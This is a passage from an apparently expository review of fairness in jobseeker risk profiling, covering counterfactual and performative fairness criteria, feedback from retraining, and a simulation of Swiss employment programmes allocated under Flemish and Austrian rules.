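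This exclusion makes sense for measuring programme effects, but it distorts a fairness test. A service scores everyone who registers, including people who will find work within weeks, and the reduced sample leaves out many of these easy cases. If one group finds work quickly more often than another, the error rates for the two groups will change by different amounts. The exclusions also depend partly on the simulated dates, so a different simulation would remove somewhat different people.

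### Criteria stated for the risk without a programme

Coston and colleagues propose replacing the recorded outcome $Y$ in fairness criteria with $Y^0$. Counterfactual separation, for example, requires

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y^0=y, A=w) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y^0=y, A=m) \quad \text{for } y = 0 \text{ and } y = 1$$

Equal opportunity is this condition restricted to $y=1$. It now compares people who would become long-term unemployed *without a programme*, including those who avoided long-term unemployment because they took part in one. Counterfactual sufficiency requires people with the same score to have the same risk without a programme, regardless of their group. Statistical parity stays the same because it does not use an outcome.

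The doubly robust values make these criteria testable. To estimate the share of people needing help whom the model flags, an analyst adds up the values of flagged people in a group and divides by the total for the whole group:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{TPR}}^{\,0}_a = \frac{\sum_{i \in a} \hat{Y}_i\,\hat\Gamma_i}{\sum_{i \in a} \hat\Gamma_i}$$

The conflicts between criteria remain, but the relevant base rate is the share of each group that would become long-term unemployed without a programme. Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2020) call this the need rate in *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments*. In the example with two groups, the recorded base rates of 40 and 48 per cent create a conflict between separation and sufficiency, even though the need rates are equal and create none. Past programmes can also hide a conflict by making the recorded base rates similar when the need rates differ.

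Coston and colleagues prove that passing an ordinary test guarantees passing the counterfactual version only if differences between the groups in treatment and in outcomes balance out exactly. For sufficiency tested on flags, it is enough that, among people with the same flag, both groups had the same chance of treatment, both overall and among people with the same need, and would face the same risk if treated. Separation requires more, including equal recorded base rates and equal need rates. Recorded base rates differ between citizens and non-citizens in Switzerland, so a model that met separation on the Swiss records would meet the counterfactual version only by coincidence. It might still come close to meeting it, because few people attended effective programmes.

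Mishler and colleagues use a simulated school to show how large the error can get. Without a tutor, 40 per cent of a minority group and 20 per cent of the majority would fail. Among these students, 60 per cent of the minority and 40 per cent of the majority already have a tutor. A hypothetical model meets separation on recorded results because, in both groups, it flags 80 per cent of students who fail and 10 per cent of those who pass. If tutoring works for half of those who have it, these settings imply that the model flags 59 per cent of the minority students who need a tutor and 66 per cent of the majority students who do. More effective tutoring lowers both figures, to 38 and 52 per cent if it always works.

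Correcting a model to pass the ordinary test can therefore create unfairness. Coston and colleagues simulated two groups with equal need, where one received treatment 71 per cent of the time and the other 40 per cent. They then adjusted a model to equalise its error rates between the groups on the recorded outcomes. The table shows the model's false negative rates, measured here as 1 minus the average score among people who have the outcome.

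| | Group treated more often | Group treated less often |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded outcomes, before adjustment | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Recorded outcomes, after adjustment | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Outcomes without treatment, before adjustment | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Outcomes without treatment, after adjustment | 0.58 | 0.64 |

The adjustment removed a small gap between the groups as measured in the records, but it created a larger gap as measured by need, which disadvantaged the group that had already received less treatment. However, the simulated treatment cuts risk by 90 per cent, while the best Swiss courses cut it by roughly a quarter, so an employment service should expect a smaller effect than the simulation shows.

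Coston and colleagues also tested models on more than 30,000 calls to a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide whether to investigate a family. One model predicted the risk of another referral within six months if nobody investigated. Its scores seemed to fit the recorded outcomes of black and white families unequally well. But staff had investigated black families more often, which reduced their recorded risk, and a doubly robust test found that the scores fitted both groups well. Nobody can observe what would have happened to the investigated families without an investigation, so the researchers also compared the scores with social workers' later decisions. This model gave the highest scores to children whom social workers later removed from home. Under a model of recorded outcomes, more of the high-risk cases were among families that nobody had investigated.

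Mishler and colleagues adjust an existing model so that it approximately meets counterfactual separation. Their method changes some flags at random, with probabilities that depend only on a person's group and original flag. It chooses the probabilities that give the fewest weighted errors while keeping the gaps in error rates between groups below a limit set by the service. The service needs to see only the model's flags, so the method would work even if the company that sold the model keeps its design secret.

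More recent work uses the same estimates to choose programmes. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (Bearth, Lechner and colleagues, 2025) uses Swiss data to build simple assignment rules that reduce differences between groups in who gets which programme, with a relatively small loss in employment. *Evaluating Program Sequences with Double Machine Learning* (2025) extends the method to people who attend several programmes in a row. Zezulka and Genin count only a person's first programme, so their estimate of its effect may include the effects of later ones.

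Counterfactual criteria suit a service that wants to help the people at highest risk. They suit the Austrian argument less well, because it depends on who *benefits* from a programme, and measuring benefit requires both $Y^0$ and $Y^1$. Mishler and colleagues point out that these criteria cannot use both outcomes together, since nobody observes both for the same person.

### What caseworkers leave out of the file

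The main objection to all these corrections is that caseworkers act on things they never write down. *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (Mishler and Dalmasso, 2022) includes unobserved variables in its account of how people come to receive treatment, but an analyst can only adjust for what is in the file. Coston and colleagues' proofs hold even when important information is missing, but their estimates do not, so an analyst may know that the ordinary test is misleading without being able to calculate the correct result.

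For *We Would Never Write That Down* (2021), Petersen, Christensen and colleagues observed and interviewed seven caseworkers in a Danish job centre between autumn 2018 and spring 2019. The caseworkers had to place most welfare recipients in one of two official categories, "ready to work" (2.2) or "ready for activation measures" (2.3). Among themselves they made much finer distinctions, such as "light", "heavy" and "best". One caseworker ran a course on job skills and invited only "the best 2.3's", because she thought they were closest to being ready for work. In the files, the 2.3's she invited had the same category as those she didn't.

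Suppose 100 people have identical files, but 20 of them have a 50 per cent risk of long-term unemployment and the other 80 have a 75 per cent risk, so the true average is 70 per cent. The caseworker sends the 20 lower-risk people on a course that has no effect. An analyst who relies on the files will conclude that the course cuts the risk by 25 points and that the average risk without it is 75 per cent. If a caseworker chooses participants at random from a second group with the same mix of people, the analyst will correctly estimate that group's average risk at 70 per cent. A counterfactual test would then show a 5-point difference in need between the two groups, although their true need is the same. If the first caseworker had sent the people with the worst prospects instead, the analyst would underestimate that group's risk.

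Other data in the records may partly reflect caseworkers' unrecorded judgements. Petersen and colleagues note that caseworkers may consider someone "heavy" because she has been out of work for many years, and a model could learn this from employment data. But the researchers do not know whether caseworkers apply the label to everyone with such a history, and the records cannot show that someone smelled of alcohol at a meeting.

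Asking caseworkers to record more would help the analyst but could harm jobseekers. The caseworkers deliberately kept these labels out of the files because jobseekers have the right to read their files and because a label can remain in a file after the person has changed. One caseworker took over the case of a man whom a colleague had described as aggressive, and found that he was not.

The Danish evidence comes from seven caseworkers in one job centre, so it cannot be used to estimate how large the resulting error would be elsewhere. The Danish welfare recipients also often had health or addiction problems, and many had been out of work for years, unlike most people who have just registered in Switzerland. The Swiss data do include the caseworker's own rating of employability, which should capture some of what the Danish files left out. But the rating has only three levels, so caseworkers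 may still distinguish between people with the same rating, as the Danish caseworkers did within a single category.

Without assuming unconfoundedness, we can only calculate a range for the overall risk of long-term unemployment without a programme. In Zezulka and Genin's simulation data, 74 per cent of people attended no programme, and 41 per cent of them became long-term unemployed. The other 26 per cent attended one, so their outcomes without it are unknown. The overall risk without a programme is 30 per cent if none of them would have become long-term unemployed, and 56 per cent if all of them would have. The true figure is unlikely to be near either extreme, but we cannot rule them out from the records alone, and the range is much too wide for testing a gap of 4 points between women and men. To narrow it without relying on the records to account for selection, a service would have to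 assign some places by lottery.

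## Why can a model that was fair when trained fail the same test once it is used?

A model can pass a fairness test before use and fail it afterwards because caseworkers act on its predictions, and their decisions change who becomes long-term unemployed. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) use the term performativity for cases where a prediction affects the outcome it predicts. The economist Oskar Morgenstern described the problem in 1928, arguing that people would react to any authoritative economic forecast and so make it wrong.

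Acting on a prediction can make it wrong or help it come true. If a traffic service reports that a road is clear, drivers switch to it and fill it up. If a platform predicts that a visitor will like a video and displays it prominently, the visitor is more likely to click on it. A jobseeker's risk score could have either effect. Under the Flemish rule, people with high scores get earlier contact, and if this helps, fewer of them stay unemployed than the model predicted. Under the Austrian rule, people with poor predicted prospects lose support, and if they needed it, more of them stay unemployed.

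An employment service that helps people at high risk of long-term unemployment wants its predictions about them to turn out wrong. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case, in which American school districts predict which pupils will not graduate and then spend more on helping them. The more pupils this help gets to graduate, the less accurate the predictions look afterwards.

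### When only the decisions change

Mishler and Dalmasso isolate this effect by assuming that the same kinds of people register before and after the service starts using the model, and that these people would respond to programmes in the same way, so the only change is in who gets a programme.

Let $W$ stand for everything about a person that affects both the caseworker's decision and the outcome, whether or not it is in the file. Let $\pi_t(W)$ be the person's chance of getting a programme at time $t$, $\mu_0(W)$ the risk of long-term unemployment without it and $\mu_1(W)$ the risk with it. The recorded risk is then

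$$P_t(Y=1 \mid W) = (1-\pi_t(W))\,\mu_0(W) + \pi_t(W)\,\mu_1(W)$$

Only $\pi_t$ depends on time. If the model changes people's chances of getting a programme, it will usually also change their recorded risk, even though their files haven't changed.

Mishler and Dalmasso find that statistical parity still holds once the model is used, because the same model applied to the same people produces the same flags. The share of flags that prove correct and the true and false positive rates may change, because they depend on recorded outcomes. If they change by different amounts in two groups, a model that met sufficiency or separation before use no longer meets it.

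We can see when this happens for sufficiency by subtracting the recorded risk before use from the risk after use. Among flagged people in group $a$, the rate of long-term unemployment changes by

$$E\bigl[(\pi_{\text{after}}(W)-\pi_{\text{before}}(W))\,(\mu_1(W)-\mu_0(W)) \mid \hat{Y}=1, A=a\bigr]$$

When the model is used, the change in a group's rate of long-term unemployment is the change in each person's chance of entering a programme, multiplied by the programme's effect on that person and averaged over the group. Sufficiency still holds if this average is the same for both groups among people the model flags, and also the same for both groups among people it doesn't flag.

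In one of Mishler and Dalmasso's simulations, lenders decide on loans and the outcome is whether an applicant becomes a homeowner. The predictor is a random number unrelated to the applicant, so it meets separation before lenders use it. Lenders then approve more loans for people in the poorer group who have favourable predictions, and more of these people buy homes. The random number now predicts home ownership in that group, so it is more accurate there but no longer meets separation. The violation grows as lenders rely more on the predictor.

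### A programme that helps everyone and fails the test

Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men register. In each group, the model flags 400 people, and 240 of them become long-term unemployed. Of the 600 people it doesn't flag, 150 do. The service then starts using the model and gives every flagged person a programme that nobody had before. The programme harms no one, and it lowers the rate of long-term unemployment among flagged people from 60 per cent to 45 per cent for women and 54 per cent for men.

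| | Before use, both groups | After use, women | After use, men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Long-term unemployed | 39% | 33% | 36.6% |
| Long-term unemployed, among people with a flag | 60% | 45% | 54% |
| Long-term unemployed, among people without | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| True positive rate | 61.5% | 54.5% | 59.0% |
| False positive rate | 26.2% | 32.8% | 29.0% |
| Correct predictions | 69% | 63% | 66.6% |

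The model meets all four group criteria before use, but only statistical parity still holds afterwards. With the model in use, 60 fewer women and 24 fewer men become long-term unemployed, and nobody is worse off. A reader who compares the last two columns might still conclude that the model has become unfair to women, because it finds fewer of their long-term cases, wrongly flags more women and is less accurate for them.

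The error rates are misleading because when the programme keeps a correctly flagged person out of long-term unemployment, that person counts as a false positive. The model still misses 150 people in each group, but they now make up a larger share of the long-term cases among women, because the programme prevented more of the other cases among women. An ex post violation of separation or sufficiency is therefore not proof of harm.

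The table doesn't prove that the service treated men fairly either. It would look the same if the programme cut everyone's risk by 20 points but caseworkers gave it to 75 per cent of flagged women and only 30 per cent of flagged men. Men would then have reason to complain about how the service handed out places. The fairness test gives the same result whether the service treated men worse or the programme suits them less.

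A model can also pass the test after its use has harmed people. Suppose the service instead withdraws support from flagged people, and their rate of long-term unemployment rises from 60 to 70 per cent in both groups. Forty more people in each group become long-term unemployed, yet all four criteria still hold and the share of correct predictions rises from 69 to 73 per cent.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a medical case of this kind. A hypothetical hospital reserves radiotherapy for the cancer patients with the longest predicted survival, who are those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws it from the patients who would benefit most. These patients die sooner, and the model then separates long from short survival even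 better than before.

They also prove, for a simple setting with one two-valued patient feature, that if a model's scores match the actual risks both before and after use, the model cannot have changed anyone's outcome. Either the treatment decisions stayed the same, or they changed only for patients on whom the treatment has no effect. Sufficiency is less demanding because the risk at a given score need not equal the score, so a useful model can still meet it.

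### Does fairness in training rule out fairness in use?

Zezulka and Genin overstate Mishler and Dalmasso's result. In their 2024 paper, they write that meeting sufficiency or separation in training "necessitates" a later violation, and they give a formula in which sufficiency before use "entails" its failure afterwards. *Performativity and Prospective Fairness* (Zezulka and Genin, 2023), an earlier workshop version, uses the softer "virtually ensures" beside the same formula. Mishler and Dalmasso's propositions establish only that the rates *may* change and that fairness is lost *if* they change differently between groups, though their abstract is worded more strongly.

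Changing one number in the example refutes the general claim. Suppose the programme lowers the rate among flagged people to 48 per cent for both women and men. In each group, 192 flagged people and 150 others become long-term unemployed. The true positive rate is 56.1 per cent and the false positive rate is 31.6 per cent in both groups. The programme has prevented 48 cases of long-term unemployment in each group, and the model still meets every criterion.

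No model meets a fairness criterion exactly on real records, so the size of the new gap matters more than its existence. "Virtually ensures" could be defended on the ground that two groups will hardly ever have *exactly* the same attendance and the same benefit, but the resulting gap can be small. The best Swiss courses cut the risk of long-term unemployment by about 11 points. If the scores led caseworkers to raise attendance by 20 percentage points among flagged women and by 10 among flagged men, the two groups' rates of long-term unemployment would fall by 2.2 and 1.1 points. With 400 flagged people in each group, chance alone would usually produce a gap larger than this 1.1-point difference.

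For separation, however, violation is unavoidable in one common case. Suppose that the groups have different base rates, that the model misses some long-term cases, and that its use changes outcomes only for flagged people. Let $\delta$ be the share of long-term cases among flagged people that the programme prevents, and $p$ the base rate before use. The new rates are

$$\mathrm{TPR}_{\text{after}} = \frac{(1-\delta)\,\mathrm{TPR}}{1-\delta\,\mathrm{TPR}} \qquad \mathrm{FPR}_{\text{after}} = 1-\frac{1-\mathrm{FPR}}{1+\delta\,\mathrm{TPR}\,\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

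The true positive rate falls as $\delta$ rises, regardless of the base rate, so it stays equal across groups only if $\delta$ is the same in both. But even with the same $\delta$, the false positive rate rises more in the group where long-term unemployment is more common, because it also depends on the base rate. Separation therefore fails unless the programme has no effect.

For example, suppose the base rate of long-term unemployment is 40 per cent for women and 20 per cent for men, and the model has a true positive rate of 75 per cent and a false positive rate of 20 per cent for both. If the programme prevents a third of the long-term cases among flagged people in each group, the true positive rate falls to 66.7 per cent for both, but the false positive rate rises to 31.4 per cent for women and 24.7 per cent for men. The model still satisfies equal opportunity but no longer satisfies separation,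 even though the programme was equally effective for both groups.

### Training the next model on altered outcomes

A service that retrains its model regularly, as Räz recommends, trains each new version on outcomes that the previous one helped to produce.

In the first example, the flagged people have a risk of 60 per cent without the programme. The programme lowers it to 45 per cent for the women and 54 per cent for the men. Suppose the service retrains its model each year on only the previous year's records, the model's inputs distinguish women from men, and the service flags everyone with a predicted risk above 50 per cent.

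| Year | Predicted risk, women | Predicted risk, men | Who gets the programme | Recorded rate, women | Recorded rate, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | Both | 45% | 54% |
| 2 | 45% | 54% | Men only | 60% | 54% |
| 3 | 60% | 54% | Both | 45% | 54% |

If the model predicts that women have a 60 per cent risk of long-term unemployment, they get a place on the programme and their actual rate is 45 per cent. The model retrained on that year's records then predicts 45 per cent, so women get no help the next year and their rate is 60 per cent. Women therefore lose the programme every second year because it worked the year before. The model is wrong about them every year, and retraining will never correct it because each new prediction changes whether they get help.

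In the 1950s, the economists Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon found that a public prediction can come true even though people react to it, if the outcome changes continuously with the prediction. The cutoff at 50 per cent breaks this condition. Suppose the service replaces it with a lottery in which a person's chance of a place equals her score $R$. The women's rate is then $0.60 - 0.15R$, which equals the score when $R$ is about 0.52. The men's rate is $0.60 - 0.06R$, which equals the score at about 0.57. Retraining soon reaches these values. The women's score goes from 0.60 to 0.51, then to 0.52, where it stays.

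Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call a model performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that its own use produces. They report a theorem that repeated retraining reaches a stable model if the data change little enough when the model changes and the measure of error is suitably smooth. They also compare stable models to echo chambers, because the new data never contradict them.

In the lottery, both scores match the records, so they would pass a sufficiency test. But 57 per cent of the men and only 52 per cent of the women get a place, although both groups have the same risk without the programme and women benefit more from it. A model trained on the risk *without* the programme would give everyone a score of 0.60 each year.

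### When decisions change people's prospects

The lottery example assumes that each year's jobseekers resemble the last, but a decision can change a person's prospects the next time she applies for something. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018), Liu, Dean and colleagues study this with a model of bank lending. A bank chooses a minimum credit score for each of two groups. Borrowers' scores then rise if they repay and fall if they default. They examine whether imposing a fairness criterion on the bank raises the disadvantaged group's average score.

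Suppose that repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score by 50 points and defaulting lowers it by 100. Borrowers' scores then rise on average if their chance of repaying is above two-thirds. If the bank earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, it needs a chance of at least 80 per cent to break even. A bank that cares only about profit will therefore refuse people between two-thirds and 80 per cent, even though a loan would raise their scores on average. If a fairness criterion makes the bank lend more to the disadvantaged group, that group's average score will rise at first, but further loans to people below two-thirds will lower it.

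Liu and colleagues prove that when a bank's lending must satisfy statistical parity or equal opportunity, the disadvantaged group can end up better off, unchanged or worse off. Statistical parity can do harm when the disadvantaged group is small, because the bank then equalizes lending rates mainly by lending much more to that group. Equal opportunity can make the bank lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would for profit alone, if it was already lending to a larger share of that group's reliable borrowers than of the other group's. Both criteria do better when the bank underestimates how likely the disadvantaged group is to repay, since it is then refusing more people who would repay.

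Like a loan, a training programme can leave people worse off, as job-search training seems to have done in Switzerland. If an employment service flagged more non-citizens as at risk of long-term unemployment to reach statistical parity, and sent them all to such training, it could harm the group it meant to help.

*The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that fairness can also cost a lender less than it appears to on old data. It compares lending policies that give different weights to fairness, evaluating each on the population that policy would produce. Under one of its definitions of fairness, which aims to reduce the burden on the worst-off group and never lowers a group's acceptance rate, a policy with enough weight on fairness can also reduce the lender's losses. This happens if accepting disadvantaged applicants at the lender's break-even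 point becomes less costly to the lender than refusing them. If the aim is to equalise the two groups' burdens, the lender's gain on the disadvantaged group must also exceed its loss on the advantaged one.

Valdrighi and colleagues also warn that accuracy can be a misleading measure of success. A lender's prediction errors can fall because applicants have become less likely to repay, which makes it easier to refuse them correctly. In the same way, withdrawing support from flagged jobseekers made the model described above more accurate.

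Decisions can also change the base rates that put the fairness criteria in conflict. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) reports that Somerstep and colleagues showed an institution can achieve fairness by steering the population towards a state in which the groups no longer differ. The survey *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) describes a labour-market model by Hu and Chen in which statistical parity in temporary jobs leads to a fairer long-run balance in permanent ones.

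### A simulated employment service

*Modelling the long-term fairness dynamics of data-driven targeted help on job seekers* (Scher, Kopeinik and colleagues, 2023) presents the model closest to profiling. It was inspired by the Austrian system but uses only artificial data. Each jobseeker has two skills, one of which is lower on average in a disadvantaged group. Employers see both skills, but the employment service sees only the one that does not differ between the groups. The service uses past cases to predict who will take long to find work. It refits this prediction as new cases are added, so the help it gives increasingly affects the data it learns from.

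In a simulation by Scher and colleagues, people with good predicted prospects get one round of help and return to the job market at once. People with poor predicted prospects get six rounds and spend five time steps away from the market. The researchers compare a prediction that uses group membership with one that does not. They also vary who benefits from the help and whether employers favour the advantaged group, and average the results over ten runs of each version.

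When the prediction used group membership, the skills gap among current jobseekers narrowed in every version, though it never closed. Without group membership, the gap barely changed, with one exception. This is probably because the service had no data on the skill in which the groups differed, so using group membership led it to place more disadvantaged people in the longer programme, where they gained more skills.

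When employers were unbiased, roughly 10 to 20 per cent of the people the service classed as having poor prospects had good ones, and the service would have classed them correctly if they had belonged to the other group. When employers were biased, the share was about twice as high. In both cases, the service kept these people off the job market because of their group.

The exception arose when only people with good predicted prospects received help and employers were biased. The gap then narrowed even when the prediction did not use group membership, because the most skilled people in the advantaged group found jobs and left the register. Those who remained were less skilled, so the jobseekers in the two groups became more alike, although nothing had improved for the disadvantaged group. A real service that tracked the gap on its register could mistake this for progress.

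Scher and colleagues also report that using group membership reversed a small gap in equal opportunity, from favouring the advantaged group to favouring the disadvantaged one. But they describe the measure inconsistently. They call it a difference in true negative rates, which would compare error rates, but explain it as the share of poor-prospect predictions that are correct, which bears on sufficiency.

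*From Skill Extraction to Multistakeholder Recommendation* (Forster, Autischer and colleagues, 2026) cites the simulation as a reason to monitor job-matching systems over time. The simulation can show that short-term and long-term effects may differ, but not how large the difference would be in a real service. In the simulation, help never lowers anyone's skills and there is no general shortage of jobs. People who find work never return to the register, and newcomers come from an unchanging population, so the model leaves out jobseekers whose earlier treatment by the service affects their next spell of unemployment.

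## Do fairer predictions narrow the gaps in long-term unemployment?

In Zezulka and Genin's simulation with Swiss records, predictions made under fairness constraints narrowed the gap in long-term unemployment between women and men less than unconstrained predictions did. The constraints made the model treat women and men more equally, so fewer places on effective courses went to women. The difference is small at the number of places the employment service had in 2003, and it depends on uncertain estimates of how much each programme helps each person.

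### Forecasting group rates from old records

A service that plans to allocate places by risk score would like to know in advance how many women and men will become long-term unemployed under the new rule. Zezulka and Genin prove that, under five assumptions, old records and a precise description of the rule are enough to calculate this. The forecast for group $a$ once the rule is in use is

$$P_{\text{after}}(Y=1 \mid A=a) = \sum_{x,\,d} h_a(x,d)\; s_a(x)\; q_a(d \mid x)$$

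The sum covers every combination of file $x$ and programme $d$ that will occur in the group under the new rule. $h_a(x,d)$ is the share of people in the group with that file and programme who became long-term unemployed in the past, and $s_a(x)$ is the share of the group with that file. Both come from the old records. Only $q_a(d \mid x)$, the chance that a person in the group with file $x$ gets programme $d$, changes with the rule.

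In their 2023 workshop paper, Zezulka and Genin apply the formula to an invented service. Care obligations raise the risk of long-term unemployment by 30 percentage points, and 60 per cent of women and 20 per cent of men have them. Higher education lowers the risk by 20 points and is equally common in both groups. The service's only programme also lowers the risk by 20 points, for everyone. Without it, 64 per cent of women and 52 per cent of men would become long-term unemployed, so each group's rate depends on how many of its members get a place:

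| | Women with a place | Men with a place | Long-term unemployed, women | Long-term unemployed, men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random places | 40% | 40% | 56% | 44% | 12 |
| Flemish rule (highest risks) | 60% | 20% | 52% | 48% | 4 |
| Austrian rule (middle risks) | 29% | 56% | 58% | 41% | 17 |

Both rules use the same scores, so a fairness test of the scores would give the same result for both. The Austrian rule also reduces overall long-term unemployment from 50 to 49 per cent, but only because, with the paper's settings, it gives places to about 43 per cent of jobseekers instead of 40.

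### Five assumptions and how each could fail

**Consistency** means that a person's recorded outcome is the potential outcome for the programme she attended. This is doubtful when one label covers several programmes. Bearth and colleagues note that "language courses" in the Swiss records include both local and foreign languages. If a new rule filled these courses with recent immigrants learning German, the results of earlier participants who learned English would poorly predict theirs.

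**Unconfoundedness** means that people with identical files had the same prospects, whether or not they went on to attend a programme. This has to hold before and after the change. A fully automatic rule would guarantee it afterwards, because the rule uses only the file. If caseworkers can override the queue, they may still act on impressions they never write down, and the assumption could then fail.

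**No unprecedented decisions** means that the new rule never sends people to a programme that people like them had no chance of attending before. Only 423 people in the simulation data took vocational training, and about 135 of them were women. There may have been no unskilled women over 50 among them, in which case the formula has no past outcomes to use for that group. Bearth and colleagues, who use the same Swiss records, excluded about 8.5 per cent of their 64,262 people because too few comparable people had taken some of the options. Zezulka and Genin's sample has 64,296 people, almost exactly as many as Bearth and colleagues had before this exclusion.

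**Stable effects** means that a programme helps people with a given file as much after the change as before, even if many more people attend. This fails if participants get jobs that other jobseekers would otherwise have got. *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2013) tested this with job placement assistance for young, educated jobseekers in France. In each of 235 labour markets, the researchers randomly set the share of eligible jobseekers assigned to the programme, from none to all, and then randomly chose who was assigned. They could then compare unassigned jobseekers in markets where many others were assigned with jobseekers in markets where nobody was.

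Crépon and colleagues found that people assigned to the programme were more likely to have a stable job after eight months. But these gains did not last, and they came partly at the expense of eligible jobseekers without a place, especially in weak labour markets. They concluded that the programme had very little net benefit. Suppose a Swiss course keeps 100 women out of long-term unemployment, but 60 of their jobs would otherwise have gone to other women on the register. Under the formula, long-term unemployment among women falls by 100 cases, when the true reduction is 40.

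**No feedback** means the same mix of people registers before and after the change. Zezulka and Genin admit this is strictly false, since a caseworker's decisions affect the work history of people who later lose their jobs again. They hope the effect is small because far more people are employed than unemployed. But many jobseekers have been unemployed before. The German records described earlier contain about two spells of unemployment per person over seven years.

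A recession could break several of these assumptions at once. Zezulka and Genin reply that they want to isolate the effect of the rule with everything else unchanged, not to predict the economy. This defence works for a recession that would have happened anyway, but not for displacement, which the rule itself can cause.

### How the simulation works

The simulation uses half of the Swiss sample, 32,148 people, and the other half to train the models. It has four steps:

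1. Zezulka and Genin estimate each person's risk of long-term unemployment under each of the six programmes and under none, using the doubly robust method described earlier.
2. They compute three risk scores for each person, one without a fairness constraint, one constrained towards statistical parity between women and men, and one constrained towards equal opportunity.
3. They put people in a queue. The Flemish rule ranks everyone from the highest risk to the lowest. The Austrian rule does the same for people between the 30th and 70th percentiles of risk, and puts everyone else behind them in random order.
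4. They go down the queue and give each person either the best programme for that person that still has places or a randomly chosen programme with places left. They start with the number of places in 2003, and then multiply it by two, three, four and five.

A group's result is the average of its members' estimated risks under the programmes they receive. Zezulka and Genin intend the best-programme and random-programme versions as upper and lower bounds on how well caseworkers would choose. However, the low gains of language-course participants suggest that caseworkers can do worse than random assignment.

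The simulated rules are simpler than the real ones. The simulated scores use sensitive attributes such as gender, which the real Flemish model no longer does. Under the simulated Austrian rule, people with poor prospects can still take any leftover places.

### What the constraints did to the scores

The table compares women with men, assuming the service flags everyone with a score above 0.5. A positive number means the figure is higher for women.

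| Women minus men, in points | No constraint | Statistical parity | Equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 11.6 | 4.1 | 1.9 |
| True positive rate | 17.3 | 7.0 | 4.4 |
| False positive rate | 6.2 | 0.5 | −1.4 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 6.2 | 7.2 | 8.1 |

Neither constraint closes the gap it targets, because Zezulka and Genin chose not to enforce either exactly. The statistical parity constraint lets gender account for at most 1 per cent of the variation in outcomes that the model explains. The equal opportunity constraint sets a similar limit after allowing for whether people became long-term unemployed. Both limits apply to the scores as a whole, so they do not determine the gap at any particular cutoff. This may be why the gap in flag rates is smaller under the equal opportunity constraint (1.9 points) than under the parity constraint (4.1 points).

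The constraints do not reduce accuracy, which is about 64 per cent for all three scores, but they increase the last gap in the table. Without a constraint, flagged women become long-term unemployed more often than flagged men, by 6.2 points, and equal opportunity raises this to 8.1. A woman therefore has to be at higher risk than a man, on average, before the constrained model flags her. Zezulka and Genin describe the unconstrained scores as approximately calibrated for both groups, so the constraints move scores that nearly met sufficiency further from it.

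### What happened to the gender gap

In the records, women's rate of long-term unemployment was 3.9 points higher than men's. The simulated gaps, also in points, are as follows:

| | 2003 places, no constraint | 2003 places, parity | 2003 places, equal opportunity | Five times the places, no constraint | Five times the places, parity | Five times the places, equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
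| Flemish rule, best programme | 3.2 | 3.9 | 4.1 | 0.9 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| Flemish rule, random programme | 3.6 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| Austrian rule, best programme | 3.4 | 3.8 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| Austrian rule, random programme | 3.7 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.2 |

Both constraints leave a wider gap than the unconstrained score in every row. Under the Flemish rule with the best programme and the 2003 places, equal opportunity raises women's long-term unemployment rate from 40.4 to 40.9 per cent and lowers men's from 37.2 to 36.8. The simulation includes about 14,100 women and 18,000 men, so about 70 more women and 70 fewer men end up in long-term unemployment. With five times the places, it is about 155 more women and 180 fewer men.

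This happens because women have higher scores than men without constraints, so more of them are near the front of the queue. The constraints make the two groups' scores more alike. Suppose one place is left on a computer course, and a woman with a score of 0.52 is just ahead of a man with 0.50. If a constraint changes her score to 0.49 and his to 0.51, he gets the place, although neither person's actual risk has changed.

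A person's position in the queue matters because places in effective programmes are scarce. Vocational, computer and language courses, which have the clearest benefits, had 1,592 places in total, enough for 5 per cent of the jobseekers. Job-search training, which seems to do harm on average, had 5,868 places. People at the front of the queue can choose among all the programmes, but people further back find the small ones full. Being near the front helps even when programmes are assigned at random, because the small ones still fill first. With five times the places, the three effective courses have room for about a quarter of the jobseekers, so the order of the queue affects many more people.

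With five times as many places, the gap is narrower than in the records even under a fairness constraint, falling from 3.9 points to between 2.6 and 3.2. Zezulka and Genin call a gap of 3.0 points "relatively unchanged", but it is almost a quarter smaller than the gap in the records. Under the Flemish rule with the best programme, the unconstrained score narrows the gap further, but most of that additional narrowing is lost when a constraint is added.

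### What happened to the citizenship gap

The constraints applied only to gender, but Zezulka and Genin also report the gap between non-citizens and citizens, which was 15.8 points in the records:

| | 2003 places, no constraint | 2003 places, parity | 2003 places, equal opportunity | Five times the places, no constraint | Five times the places, parity | Five times the places, equal opportunity |
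|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flemish rule, best programme | 9.5 | 9.7 | 9.7 | 4.6 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| Flemish rule, random programme | 11.4 | 11.4 | 11.5 | 9.0 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| Austrian rule, best programme | 9.7 | 10.1 | 10.1 | 5.3 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| Austrian rule, random programme | 11.7 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 9.5 | 10.2 | 10.2 |

(The published table for five times the places seems to have the labels for citizens and non-citizens swapped. It gives citizens the higher rate of long-term unemployment before the change, 51.5 per cent, which is the rate for non-citizens everywhere else in the paper.)

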